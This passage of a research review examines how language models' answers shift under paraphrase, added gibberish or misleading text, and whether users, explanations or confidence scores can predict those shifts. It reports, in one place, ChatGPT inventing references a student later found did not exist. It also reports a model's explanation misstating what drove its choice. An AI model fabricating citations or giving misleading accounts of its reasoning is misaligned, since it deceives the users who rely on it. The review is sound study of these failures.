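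Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a language model acting as judge, which decides whether a reply means the same as the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the older method. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a scoring program works if it is flexible enough.

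This is a convincing objection to many reports of large swings in average scores, although Hua and colleagues did not rerun Sclar's experiment, so their results don't show how much of the 76 points it explains. But a stable average can hide changes on individual questions, and their data contain many. They had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, the model answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

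Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability. The figure is lower, at 52%, for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and highest, at 88%, for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But a model that is wrong 12 times out of 12 also counts as stable. The model they graded on SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini, got only about 16% of such questions right when Faghih and colleagues tested it, so most of its stability there probably came from consistently wrong answers.

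### Paraphrases of the same question

Faghih and colleagues looked for such changes question by question. They tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025 and six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, on four benchmarks. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and TruthfulQA uses questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics.

The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each question by, for example, reordering the clauses or using a casual tone. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini confirmed that the paraphrase and the original had the same meaning and a second program found that each implied the other. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed these checks. The paper does not give the number for the other benchmarks.

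To rule out chance, the researchers used fixed decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. On factual questions, they accepted a verdict only if at least three of four judge models agreed, and on mathematics they treated forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on three of the benchmarks. Its last two columns cover only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording.

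| Benchmark | Original right | Right in every wording | Some disagreement between wordings | Majority of paraphrases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 70.0% | 25.9% | 1.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 22.7% | 5.8% |
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 33.9% | 11.3% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% over all the wordings, a few points below its score on the originals. Its all-versions accuracy was 70.0%, so it got at least one rewording wrong for about a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly in their original wording.

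Only 1.9% of GPT-4.1's correct answers were outvoted, because one failed paraphrase is enough for disagreement, but more than half must fail for an answer to be outvoted. If a question has eight paraphrases and each independently has a 3.5% chance of failing, at least one will fail for 25% of such questions, but five or more will almost never fail. GPT-4.1's 1.9% is well above that, so its failures were not independent. It failed on most paraphrases of a few questions, and the rest of the disagreement came from questions where only a minority of paraphrases failed.

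A user who rewords a question once therefore runs a much smaller risk than the 70.0% suggests. The published averages imply that when GPT-4.1 got the original right, it also got a given paraphrase right roughly 92 to 95% of the time. All-versions accuracy can fall but not rise as a tester adds paraphrases. In the invented example, three paraphrases would produce a failure for 10% of questions instead of 25%. The 70.0% is based on about eight rewordings, so it isn't comparable with a score from a test that used three.

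On SimpleQA, about a third of the questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly failed in at least one other wording, and one in nine failed in most wordings. Some of these failures are fairly harmless, because they include declining to answer, which at least warns the user. GPT-4o, for instance, declined 56% of the original questions and 64% of all the wordings, while its wrong answers fell from 24% to 19%.

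The same distinction matters for the paper's headline finding that rewording changes the verdict on up to 23% of questions. Two results reach that level. In one, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 on MATH-500, all the changes were between right and wrong. In the other, the 1.7-billion-parameter version on TruthfulQA, about 6% of the questions went from right to not right and about 6% went the other way, so the score was 16.9% both on the originals and by majority vote. The remaining changes on TruthfulQA were between a wrong answer and no answer.

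The paper gives two figures for the share of GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in every wording: 70.0% and, elsewhere, 87.2%, with a lower rate of disagreement. The 87.2% cannot be right if the average and majority scores are. The 70.0% is consistent with both scores and with the finding that GPT-4.1 answered 96.5% of the questions correctly in at least one wording, which leaves 26.5% with mixed results.

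### Are the paraphrases sound?

A bigger doubt about the 70.0% is whether every paraphrase asked the same question. Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs, and on GSM8K their judgements matched the automatic checks 92.4% of the time. If the other 7.6% of paraphrases asked something different and were scattered at random, then at 8.4 paraphrases per question, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. That is nearly twice the share on which GPT-4.1 gave mixed results. Many faults would leave the correct answer unchanged, but faulty paraphrases could still account for a good part of the disagreement.

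The scores of the stronger models also suggest that some paraphrases are faulty. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the largest Qwen 3 all averaged four to six points lower across all the wordings than on the originals. Paraphrases that accidentally changed the problem would lower every model's score in this way, but scores would also drop if the models had memorised the originals.

Faghih and colleagues tried a stricter check, in which GPT-5 also had to accept each paraphrase. Agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which the original's verdict differed from the majority's fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama 3 8B, a small and much weaker model, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%.

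The researchers conclude that the stricter check leaves their findings intact. That seems right for weak models, which do change their answers when someone rewords a question. But for strong models, a third to a half of the reversals disappeared, so the 70.0% probably understates how well GPT-4.1 handles accurate paraphrases. The SimpleQA results look more reliable, because the annotators agreed with the checks on 96.9% of those pairs. A one-sentence factual question is easier to reword faithfully than a story with several quantities.

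### When only the rewording succeeds

Rewording a question can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. GPT-4.1 answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 48% of the GSM8K questions it got wrong in their original wording, 45% of those in TruthfulQA and 20% of those in SimpleQA. This is evidence that memorisation of the original wording does not fully explain why answers change when questions are reworded.

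Faghih and colleagues take one success as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge and fails to retrieve it. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model can write anything. A model that correctly names the capital of France, for example, has picked one city out of thousands. The argument is reasonable for many questions, and it fits the earlier distinction between competence and performance. It is weaker when the model has already narrowed the answer down. A model choosing between 1987 and 1988 will probably give the right year at least once in eight more tries.

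The user sees several different answers and does not know which one to believe. As a possible remedy, the researchers had models write their own paraphrases of SimpleQA questions before giving a single answer. Six of seven models got more questions right. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no change in how many it got wrong.

For several of the other models, wrong answers increased far more than correct ones. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it stopped declining questions it could not answer. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, correct answers rose by 1.3 percentage points and wrong ones by 28. In these models, the method mostly replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, although the paper describes it as a way to recover hidden knowledge.

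### Meaningless text in front of a question

People can always argue about whether a paraphrase has changed a question's meaning. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, avoided this problem by leaving the question unchanged and putting gibberish in front of it. They built ten texts of about 21,000 characters each from made-up words of three to eight random letters. The added text is long, but a person would skip it and answer the question.

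They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times with gibberish in front, twice for each text. Let *s*ᵢ₀ be the chance that the model gets question *i* right on its own, and *s*ᵢⱼ the chance with text *j* in front. With *M* texts, the average change for that question is

Δᵢ = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢ₀.

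Instability is the average size of this change over all *N* questions, whichever way it goes:

(1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|.

If the gibberish raises the chance of success by 40 points on one question and lowers it by 40 points on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 40. To measure harm alone, the researchers rank the questions from the largest loss to the largest gain, Δ₍₁₎ ≤ Δ₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ Δ₍N₎, and take the first *m*, which make up a tenth of the total. The worst-tail loss is

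−(1/*m*) (Δ₍₁₎ + … + Δ₍m₎).

Both measures would be above zero even if the gibberish had no effect. When a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 20 attempts has a standard deviation of about 16 points. Taking absolute values stops these random differences from cancelling, and picking the worst tenth selects questions where the model did badly by chance.

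Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 experiments in which the gibberish had no effect, by drawing both sets of answers from those the model gave without it. They subtracted the average simulated result from the observed one. On GPQA, for example, GPT-5.5's raw worst-tail loss was 28.9 points. Chance alone would produce 16.8, so the corrected loss is about 12. The table gives the corrected results for five models on GPQA, in percentage points.

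| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Average accuracy can change little even when accuracy on some questions falls sharply. GPT-5.5's average moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by up to 12.2 points. Mistral-Large-3's average on GPQA fell by 3.0 points, while its chance of a right answer on the worst-affected tenth fell by 53.2 points. Some averages changed more, as Gemini's rose by 8.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

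The GPQA losses are fairly uncertain because a tenth of its 190 questions is only 19. As a check, the researchers used half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, which removes the bias from selecting unlucky questions. GPT-5.5 then lost 15.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 24.4, so the correction by simulation does not seem to exaggerate the loss.

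Which questions were affected depended on the model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because each model's pattern was repeatable. When the researchers split a model's answers in half at random, the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have shown up as at least 0.22. A tester therefore can't use one model to identify risky questions for users of another.

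Language models rated how ambiguous each question was, and these ratings were unrelated to the changes in GPT-5.4's accuracy when gibberish was added. Its accuracy tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without gibberish, but this inconsistency did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

Few people paste pages of gibberish into a chatbot, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random web pages and a history of other questions and answers. Both caused instability, and the question-and-answer history caused more than the gibberish did. The history is the most realistic of their tests, since people routinely ask several unrelated questions in one conversation. Even about ten tokens (the short chunks of text that models read) of gibberish had a measurable effect, but the questions affected were mostly different from those affected by ten thousand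 tokens.

### Passages that mislead

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested irrelevant passages that, unlike gibberish, look as if they might matter. Akimitsu added one such passage, typically 37 words long, to each of sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems with a single correct answer. Thirty-eight models answered each problem with and without the passage, five times with a request to explain the answer and five times without, which gave 45,402 scored responses.

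The misleading passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, from 58.7% on the clean problems. It hurt 37 of the 38 models, and the worst-affected lost 27.3 points. Its effect therefore shows up in the average, unlike that of gibberish, which helped about as often as it harmed.

Rigid scoring is unlikely to explain the drop. The drop was 21.0 points on the simplest answers, which a program marked by a fixed rule, but it was still 10.3 points on answers marked by a judge model. A second judge model agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample.

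It is harder to establish whether the passages are irrelevant. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to keep them out of training data, and shares them with researchers on request. The paper has no results from economists taking the same test. In the earlier dispute over irrelevant clauses in *GSM-Symbolic*, most of the effect disappeared after a model removed the ambiguous problems. Some of Akimitsu's passages might also confuse graduate students, and without their scores we cannot tell how much of the 12.3 points is specific to language models.

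A reader would have trouble spotting the errors. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the models gave them about as often with the passage as without it (92.4% and 93.2%). The final answer followed from the written reasoning in 84.6% of responses with the passage and 85.9% without. But the reasoning itself was worse with the passage, matching the reference solution 45.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% without.

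The loss was largest on the problems that a model itself had rated easy, at 17.6 points for the easiest quarter and 6.1 for the hardest. Part of this gap arises because the models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without the passage, so their scores on those problems could not fall.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger models change their answers less when a question is reworded. Faghih and colleagues compared the six sizes of Qwen 3, each with reasoning switched on and off. The table shows the share of correctly answered original questions for which different wordings led to different answers.

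| Benchmark | 0.6 billion parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.1% | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| MATH-500 | 32.9% | 16.3% | 4.3% |

Model size made a large difference on all three. Reasoning helped a good deal on TruthfulQA and MATH-500. The TruthfulQA comparison is rough, because the researchers excluded answers on which the judges disagreed, and the judges agreed on fewer of the reasoning model's answers.

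Reasoning helped surprisingly little on GSM8K, whose mathematics is much easier than that of MATH-500. A model that handles almost every rewording of a competition problem should not fail on a quarter of the school ones. MATH-500 may have had fewer paraphrases per question, which would lower its failure rate. Faulty paraphrases in GSM8K would also produce this gap, since reasoning cannot recover the original answer once the question has changed.

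On SimpleQA, reasoning did not help. Without reasoning, the largest Qwen 3 gave mixed results on 63% of the questions it had got right. With reasoning, the figure was 69%, though each percentage covers only about 30 to 45 questions. This makes sense for a test of recall, because a model that recalls a fact unreliably can't work it out by reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so their main results show larger losses than many users would see. Raising reasoning from off to low sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Raising it from medium to high did not reduce either model's worst-tail loss. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning setting, but asking it to work step by step cut its worst-tail loss from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA.

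With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 made almost none of the calculation mistakes that gibberish had caused before, but it still sometimes solved a different problem from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

A model's accuracy can improve without its answers becoming more stable. Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 12B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Its accuracy on an older exam benchmark rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail loss also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. This may be partly because a more accurate model has more correct answers to lose. The comparison is also weaker evidence than the tests on full replies, because the researchers scored the model using the probabilities of the answer options, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise.

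Akimitsu found no sign that reasoning protects a model from a misleading passage. The models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only five models had no reasoning mode, and Akimitsu calls the comparison a null result rather than proof that the groups are alike.

The same drop in points is a larger share of correct answers for a model that starts with a lower score. The reasoning models fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, so they kept at most 83% of their correct answers. The models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%, so they kept at most 69%. The reasoning models may well be the safer choice for someone who has just seen a correct answer, although these percentages are upper limits and the true shares could be closer together.

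The results for gibberish and for misleading passages are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues changed the reasoning setting within a single model, while Akimitsu compared different models, which also vary in age, size and training. The two kinds of text also create different difficulties. More reasoning helps a model that has made a calculation error, but a model that has mistaken an irrelevant passage for part of the problem can reason at length and still get the wrong answer. Testing whether reasoning also helps with misleading passages would require running Akimitsu's problems on the same models with reasoning switched on and off.

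## Whether people can predict what the system will do

Failures on small variants do less harm to users who know where they will happen, because those users can avoid the risky questions or check the answers. A system whose failures users can predict is interpretable in one sense of the word. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey with an application to insurance, quotes a definition that fits: "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies the idea to edited inputs, in terms of how easily a person can predict the resulting change in a model's output.

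By this definition, a system is interpretable to a person if their mental model, or picture of the system, correctly predicts what it will do on new inputs. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines the mental model as a simple function, *m*: *x* → {T, F}, that records whether the person trusts the system to solve input *x* correctly. This function predicts whether the answer will be right, but not what the answer will be. Users often can't predict the answer itself, since people who ask when a battle took place usually don't know the date. The human generalization function describes how each answer a person sees changes their mental model.

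### Three systems with the same accuracy

Imagine three systems that answer yes-or-no questions, each with 95% accuracy. The negation system ignores the word "not", so it gets the 5% of questions that contain it wrong. The random system gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, by chance. The wording system always fails on the same 5% of wordings, and nobody has found anything those wordings have in common.

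The last row of the table is for a person who knows the correct answers and everything anyone has found out about the system.

| | Negation system | Random system | Wording system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Same answer when asked the same question twice | 100% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Outputs the person can predict on new wordings | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The negation system is fully predictable even though it makes as many mistakes as the others. A user who knows about its flaw can reverse its answers to negated questions and be right every time. For that user, the system is better than one with 97% accuracy whose errors follow no pattern.

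The wording system always gives the same answer to the same wording, so people can predict its answers to wordings that somebody has already tested. On an untested wording, it is no easier to predict than the random system. Asking the random system three times and taking the majority answer cuts its error rate from 5% to about 0.7%, but repeating a question to the wording system doesn't change its answer.

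Experiments suggest that people can work well with a flawed system if its flaws are regular. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study of simulated battles in which researchers had made the AI fail in particular situations. One AI failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood this could draw the enemies out of that quadrant first. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may be a better partner than a more capable one.

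Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) varied the pattern of an AI's errors in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. People learned where the AI failed if a short rule described its errors, the errors were not random, and the task had few features to track. Questions in ordinary language have many features, so even a short rule about wording could be hard to discover. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

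### Does looking inside the model help?

Knowing about a model's internal workings is different from being able to predict what it will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) tested whether three tools that describe a model's internal activity help predict the effects of edits to its prompt. They first built a program, CHIVE, that finds odd behaviour in a model's replies and edits the prompt to look for the cause.

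In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", which does not change what the code does, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

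A second AI, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then saw the original prompt and reply and estimated whether an edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. For one tool, an explicit link appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The result applies only to these tools and to AI predictors, so better tools might still help, and people might use these tools differently.

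Some of the behaviour CHIVE found resembled that of the wording system. For example, a trivial change to the prompt might change the main character of a story from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues left such cases out of their main test because they thought no current description of a model would help to predict them. Putting the cases back did not change their conclusions about the tools.

### Feeling able to predict

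People may also be wrong about how well they can predict a system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average of their ratings. Two statements are about having seen enough examples, two about whether the system follows a pattern, and two about predictability overall.

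In a first study, 200 people saw a fictional program sort coloured shapes into two classes. Those who saw a regular version scored it about two points higher on the questionnaire than those who saw a highly random one. The questionnaire can therefore detect a difference in predictability, at least when people have no opinion about the right answer.

The second study, also with 200 people, used a real program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program adds up scores for individual words and handles negation badly. It classified "Not bad!" as negative. It correctly classified "I do not like it!" as negative, but classified the variant "I don't like it!" as positive. Participants saw the program's output for 20 examples and then predicted its output for 20 new sentences. The program got half of each set wrong.

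Participants saw either no explanations, a heatmap highlighting the words that mattered most, or a bar chart with the same information. Half of each group could also try their own sentences. Another 50 people saw no explanations and used a version of the program with medium or high random noise in its word scores.

The table shows the differences that the published estimates imply. The figures for explanations apply to people who did not try their own sentences.

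| Compared with no explanation and no noise | Feeling of predictability (1–7) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | +0.22 | +5 points |
| Bar chart | −0.08 | +4 points |
| Medium noise | about +0.1 | −15 points |
| High noise | about +0.1 | −17 points |

The program felt more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, a difference of 0.30 (*p* = 0.01) that was the clearest effect of explanations on this feeling. The difference disappeared among people who tried their own sentences. In the table of estimates, neither format differed significantly from no explanation, although the paper's text reports a barely significant difference for bar charts. So the way the program presented an explanation affected how predictable it felt, but the study is weak evidence that explanations in general make a system feel more predictable.

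Explanations had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's predictions. But each group had only 25 people, so the study can't rule out that heatmaps improved accuracy by around ten percentage points.

Noise clearly made people's predictions worse, but they did not report finding the program less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook it for knowledge of the program. Participants could not do this with the coloured shapes. Users seem likely to make the same mistake with small variants, because they know that both wordings mean the same thing and may assume that the model will treat them alike.

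The noise result warrants caution because the analysis held constant each person's score on an older questionnaire about how well they understood the program. That questionnaire also asks about predictability, and the two scores were strongly correlated (0.86). If noise lowered both, the analysis could have missed the effect.

People who trusted the program more made worse predictions, after adjusting for their other ratings. The design of the test probably explains much of this, because anyone who expected the program to always be right would have predicted only half of its outputs correctly. If the program were right 95% of the time, the same person would predict 95% of its outputs correctly, and trust might go with better predictions instead.

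Feeling more able to predict the program was associated with somewhat better predictions only after the same kind of adjustment. Without it, the correlation was 0.05, which is close to zero. Asking users whether they can predict a system is therefore a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

### Explanations that apply to other questions

Users can ask a language model to explain an answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed judging such explanations by whether they let a reader predict the model's answers to changed versions of the original question, called counterfactuals. They call this property counterfactual simulatability.

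In one example, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that most Moroccans are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered no, so its explanation, though sensible, would lead the reader to predict the wrong answer.

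To turn this into a score, Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. Let *C*\* be the set of follow-ups for which the explanation implies an answer, *h*(*x′*) the answer that a reader infers for follow-up *x′*, and *o*(*x′*) the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct:

(1/|*C*\*|) Σ **1**[*h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)],

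where **1**[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose that an explanation about pork leads to five follow-ups. One is about hotel prices, for which the explanation implies nothing, so it drops out. If the model gives the expected answer to three of the other four, the precision is 75%.

A second measure, generality, is higher when an explanation covers a wider variety of questions. "Humans do not eat meat" would be a more general explanation than "Muslims do not eat pork", though it is false. Generality and precision were almost unrelated in the experiments.

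On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Guessing would give 50%. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict what it will do.

These models are old, and the study lacks a comparison with readers who saw no explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a reader who knew the facts and simply expected correct answers might have done nearly as well as one who studied the explanations.

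### What explanations add

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to variants of 50 questions. Participants saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, and made their predictions first without and then with its explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

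The paper reports this as an improvement, but a two-point difference over about 700 predictions could be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, although some of that rise may come from considering the questions a second time.

Accuracy rose from 76% to 80% when the variant replaced a word with a closely related one, but stayed at about 53% on follow-ups written by language models. When a variant was almost a paraphrase, many participants predicted the same answer as before, and the explanation reassured them. This prediction is wrong whenever the new wording changes the model's answer, and people can't foresee that change from an explanation of why the first answer is right.

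AI predictors benefit more from explanations than the people in this study did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models used short descriptions to make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. In most tasks, the variants changed at most two details of the original description, such as the patient's age. Five other models predicted each model's answers to the variants, with and without its explanation of the original answer.

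Mayne and colleagues measured the share of wrong predictions that the explanations corrected, on balance:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, or 30%. The actual reductions in error ranged from 11% to 36.5%, corresponding to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

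Most of this benefit did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. The GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the error, while explanations from other companies' models that had given the same answer removed 31.7%. Hong and Roth (2026) found something similar in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where GPT-5-mini predicted three small models' answers to questions about a passage. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points and about the other two models by 18.2 points. Much of an explanation's value therefore seems to come from helping the predictor with the task.

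Explanations can also mislead. For 5 to 15% of the predictions in Mayne and colleagues' study, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

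Randomness accounts for only part of the remaining errors. The researchers asked two of the models every question repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that knew each model's most likely answer would remove 78% of the error for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations removed about 35% for each. Most of what the predictors still got wrong was therefore repeatable behaviour that the explanations did not convey, so these models are more like the negation or wording system than the random one.

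A tester can also question a model about its own explanation. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Cross-Examiner*. Their program extracts simple statements from the original question and the explanation, looks for ones it can connect, and turns them into yes-or-no questions with expected answers. In one case, a model had to say which of two dinner guests was "giving", the one donating items for auction or the one handing out flyers. It explained that the donor was giving items, but then chose the other guest. The program's follow-up question was whether donating items implies giving items, and a consistent model should answer yes.

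Villa and colleagues tested the quality of these follow-ups, not how often models contradict themselves. They used 20 explanations from one older model, Flan-UL2. The best version of the program produced 28 of the 40 intended questions, and raters gave full marks to 18 of those 28. The best method that used only a language model received full marks on 23 of 56 questions. Poor questions are a serious problem for this kind of test because a wrong expected answer makes a consistent model look inconsistent.

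### Confidence instead of a picture

Perhaps users don't need to understand the system. People rely on weather forecasts without knowing how forecasters produce them, because a 90% chance of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella. If a language model gave a similarly reliable probability with each answer, users could accept the answers above some threshold and check the rest, without having to learn about the model's weaknesses, such as negation and parameter names.

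For this to work, the model's confidence must be lower when it is wrong. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) measures this with

β = E[*c* | correct] − E[*c* | incorrect],

the average confidence *c* on correct answers minus the average on incorrect ones. All three imaginary systems could report 95% confidence in every answer. Their confidence would match their accuracy exactly, but β would be zero and the user would have no way of telling which answers to check.

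A better confidence signal would help most with the wording system. If the system reported 97% confidence on the wordings it handles and 60% on those it doesn't, β would be 0.37, and a user with a threshold of 90% would catch every error. A user's picture of the system couldn't do this, because nobody can describe the bad wordings. With the negation system, a picture is enough. A user without one would depend on the system to report low confidence whenever a question contained "not". With the random system, neither a picture nor a better signal can identify the errors in advance.

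Small-variant failures are a problem for both proposals. When a user sees no relevant difference between two wordings but the model gets only one right, anyone who predicts the same result for both will be wrong about one. Seeing more examples helps only if the failures have a pattern the user can recognise. Even then, the user's picture of one model may not apply to another, since gibberish affected different questions in different models.

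A confidence estimate avoids this problem only if the model makes it for the exact wording of the question. A general figure, such as 95% for arithmetic, would be the same for both versions. Mayne and colleagues describe language models' confidence estimates as inconsistent, so users can't assume the estimates are reliable. But testers can measure how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations tended to help predictors more when the model reported higher confidence, so users might be able to use confidence to decide which explanations to rely on.

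Users can roughly check an answer by asking the question in several ways and treating disagreement as a warning. If the wording system had an independent 5% chance of failing on each wording, it would fail on all three of a user's wordings only about once in 8,000 questions. But the negation system would give the same wrong answer to every version that contained "not", and this consistency would make the user more confident in the wrong answer.

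## Trust before and after a failure on a variant

People often trust systems they can't predict. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers definitions that help to tell whether the system deserves that trust or the person is just lucky.

A person trusts a system with a task if they believe it can do the task and accept the risk that it won't. Someone who asks a chatbot a question they can already answer isn't trusting it, because they take no risk. A system is trustworthy for a task if it can do the task. This is a property of the system, whereas trust is a person's attitude, so either can exist without the other.

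Experimenters usually use "reliance" to mean what people do with a system's output, and they often measure it by how often people adopt the system's answer. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. Jacovi and colleagues instead use the word for trust in things to which people attribute no intentions, such as a stool.

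Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which means the trust would change if somebody made the system better or worse at the task. A user might instead trust a model because its interface looks professional. Good interfaces and good models both take money to build, so they often occur together, and the model may never fail this user. The trust is still unwarranted, because the user would trust a worse model with the same interface just as much.

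Trust of this kind seems common. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two answers to the same query, one objectively better than the other, and asked which was more trustworthy. Many people picked the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

By the same test, a correct answer can warrant trust on the original question without warranting it on variants. If an engineer alters a model so that it fails on rewordings of a question but still answers the original correctly, a user who has seen only the original answer will trust the model with rewordings as much as before, so that trust is unwarranted. But if both answers come from one general ability, damaging that ability will probably spoil the original answer too, and the user's trust will fall. One question in one wording is also a very small test, and Jacovi and colleagues make a similar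 point that formal tests justify trust only if the tested cases represent those the user will bring later.

### Trusted to do what?

Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" for what a person trusts a system to do, and they want every claim about trust to state the contract. They quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who was sure his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure it would crash on long ones. Asking how much he trusted the program overall would make little sense.

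Chatbot users make such distinctions too. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, who trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and least for entertainment and producing citations. One postgraduate had trusted it to gather information, then looked up its references and found they did not exist. After that, the student no longer trusted it in "more complex situations", a much wider category than references.

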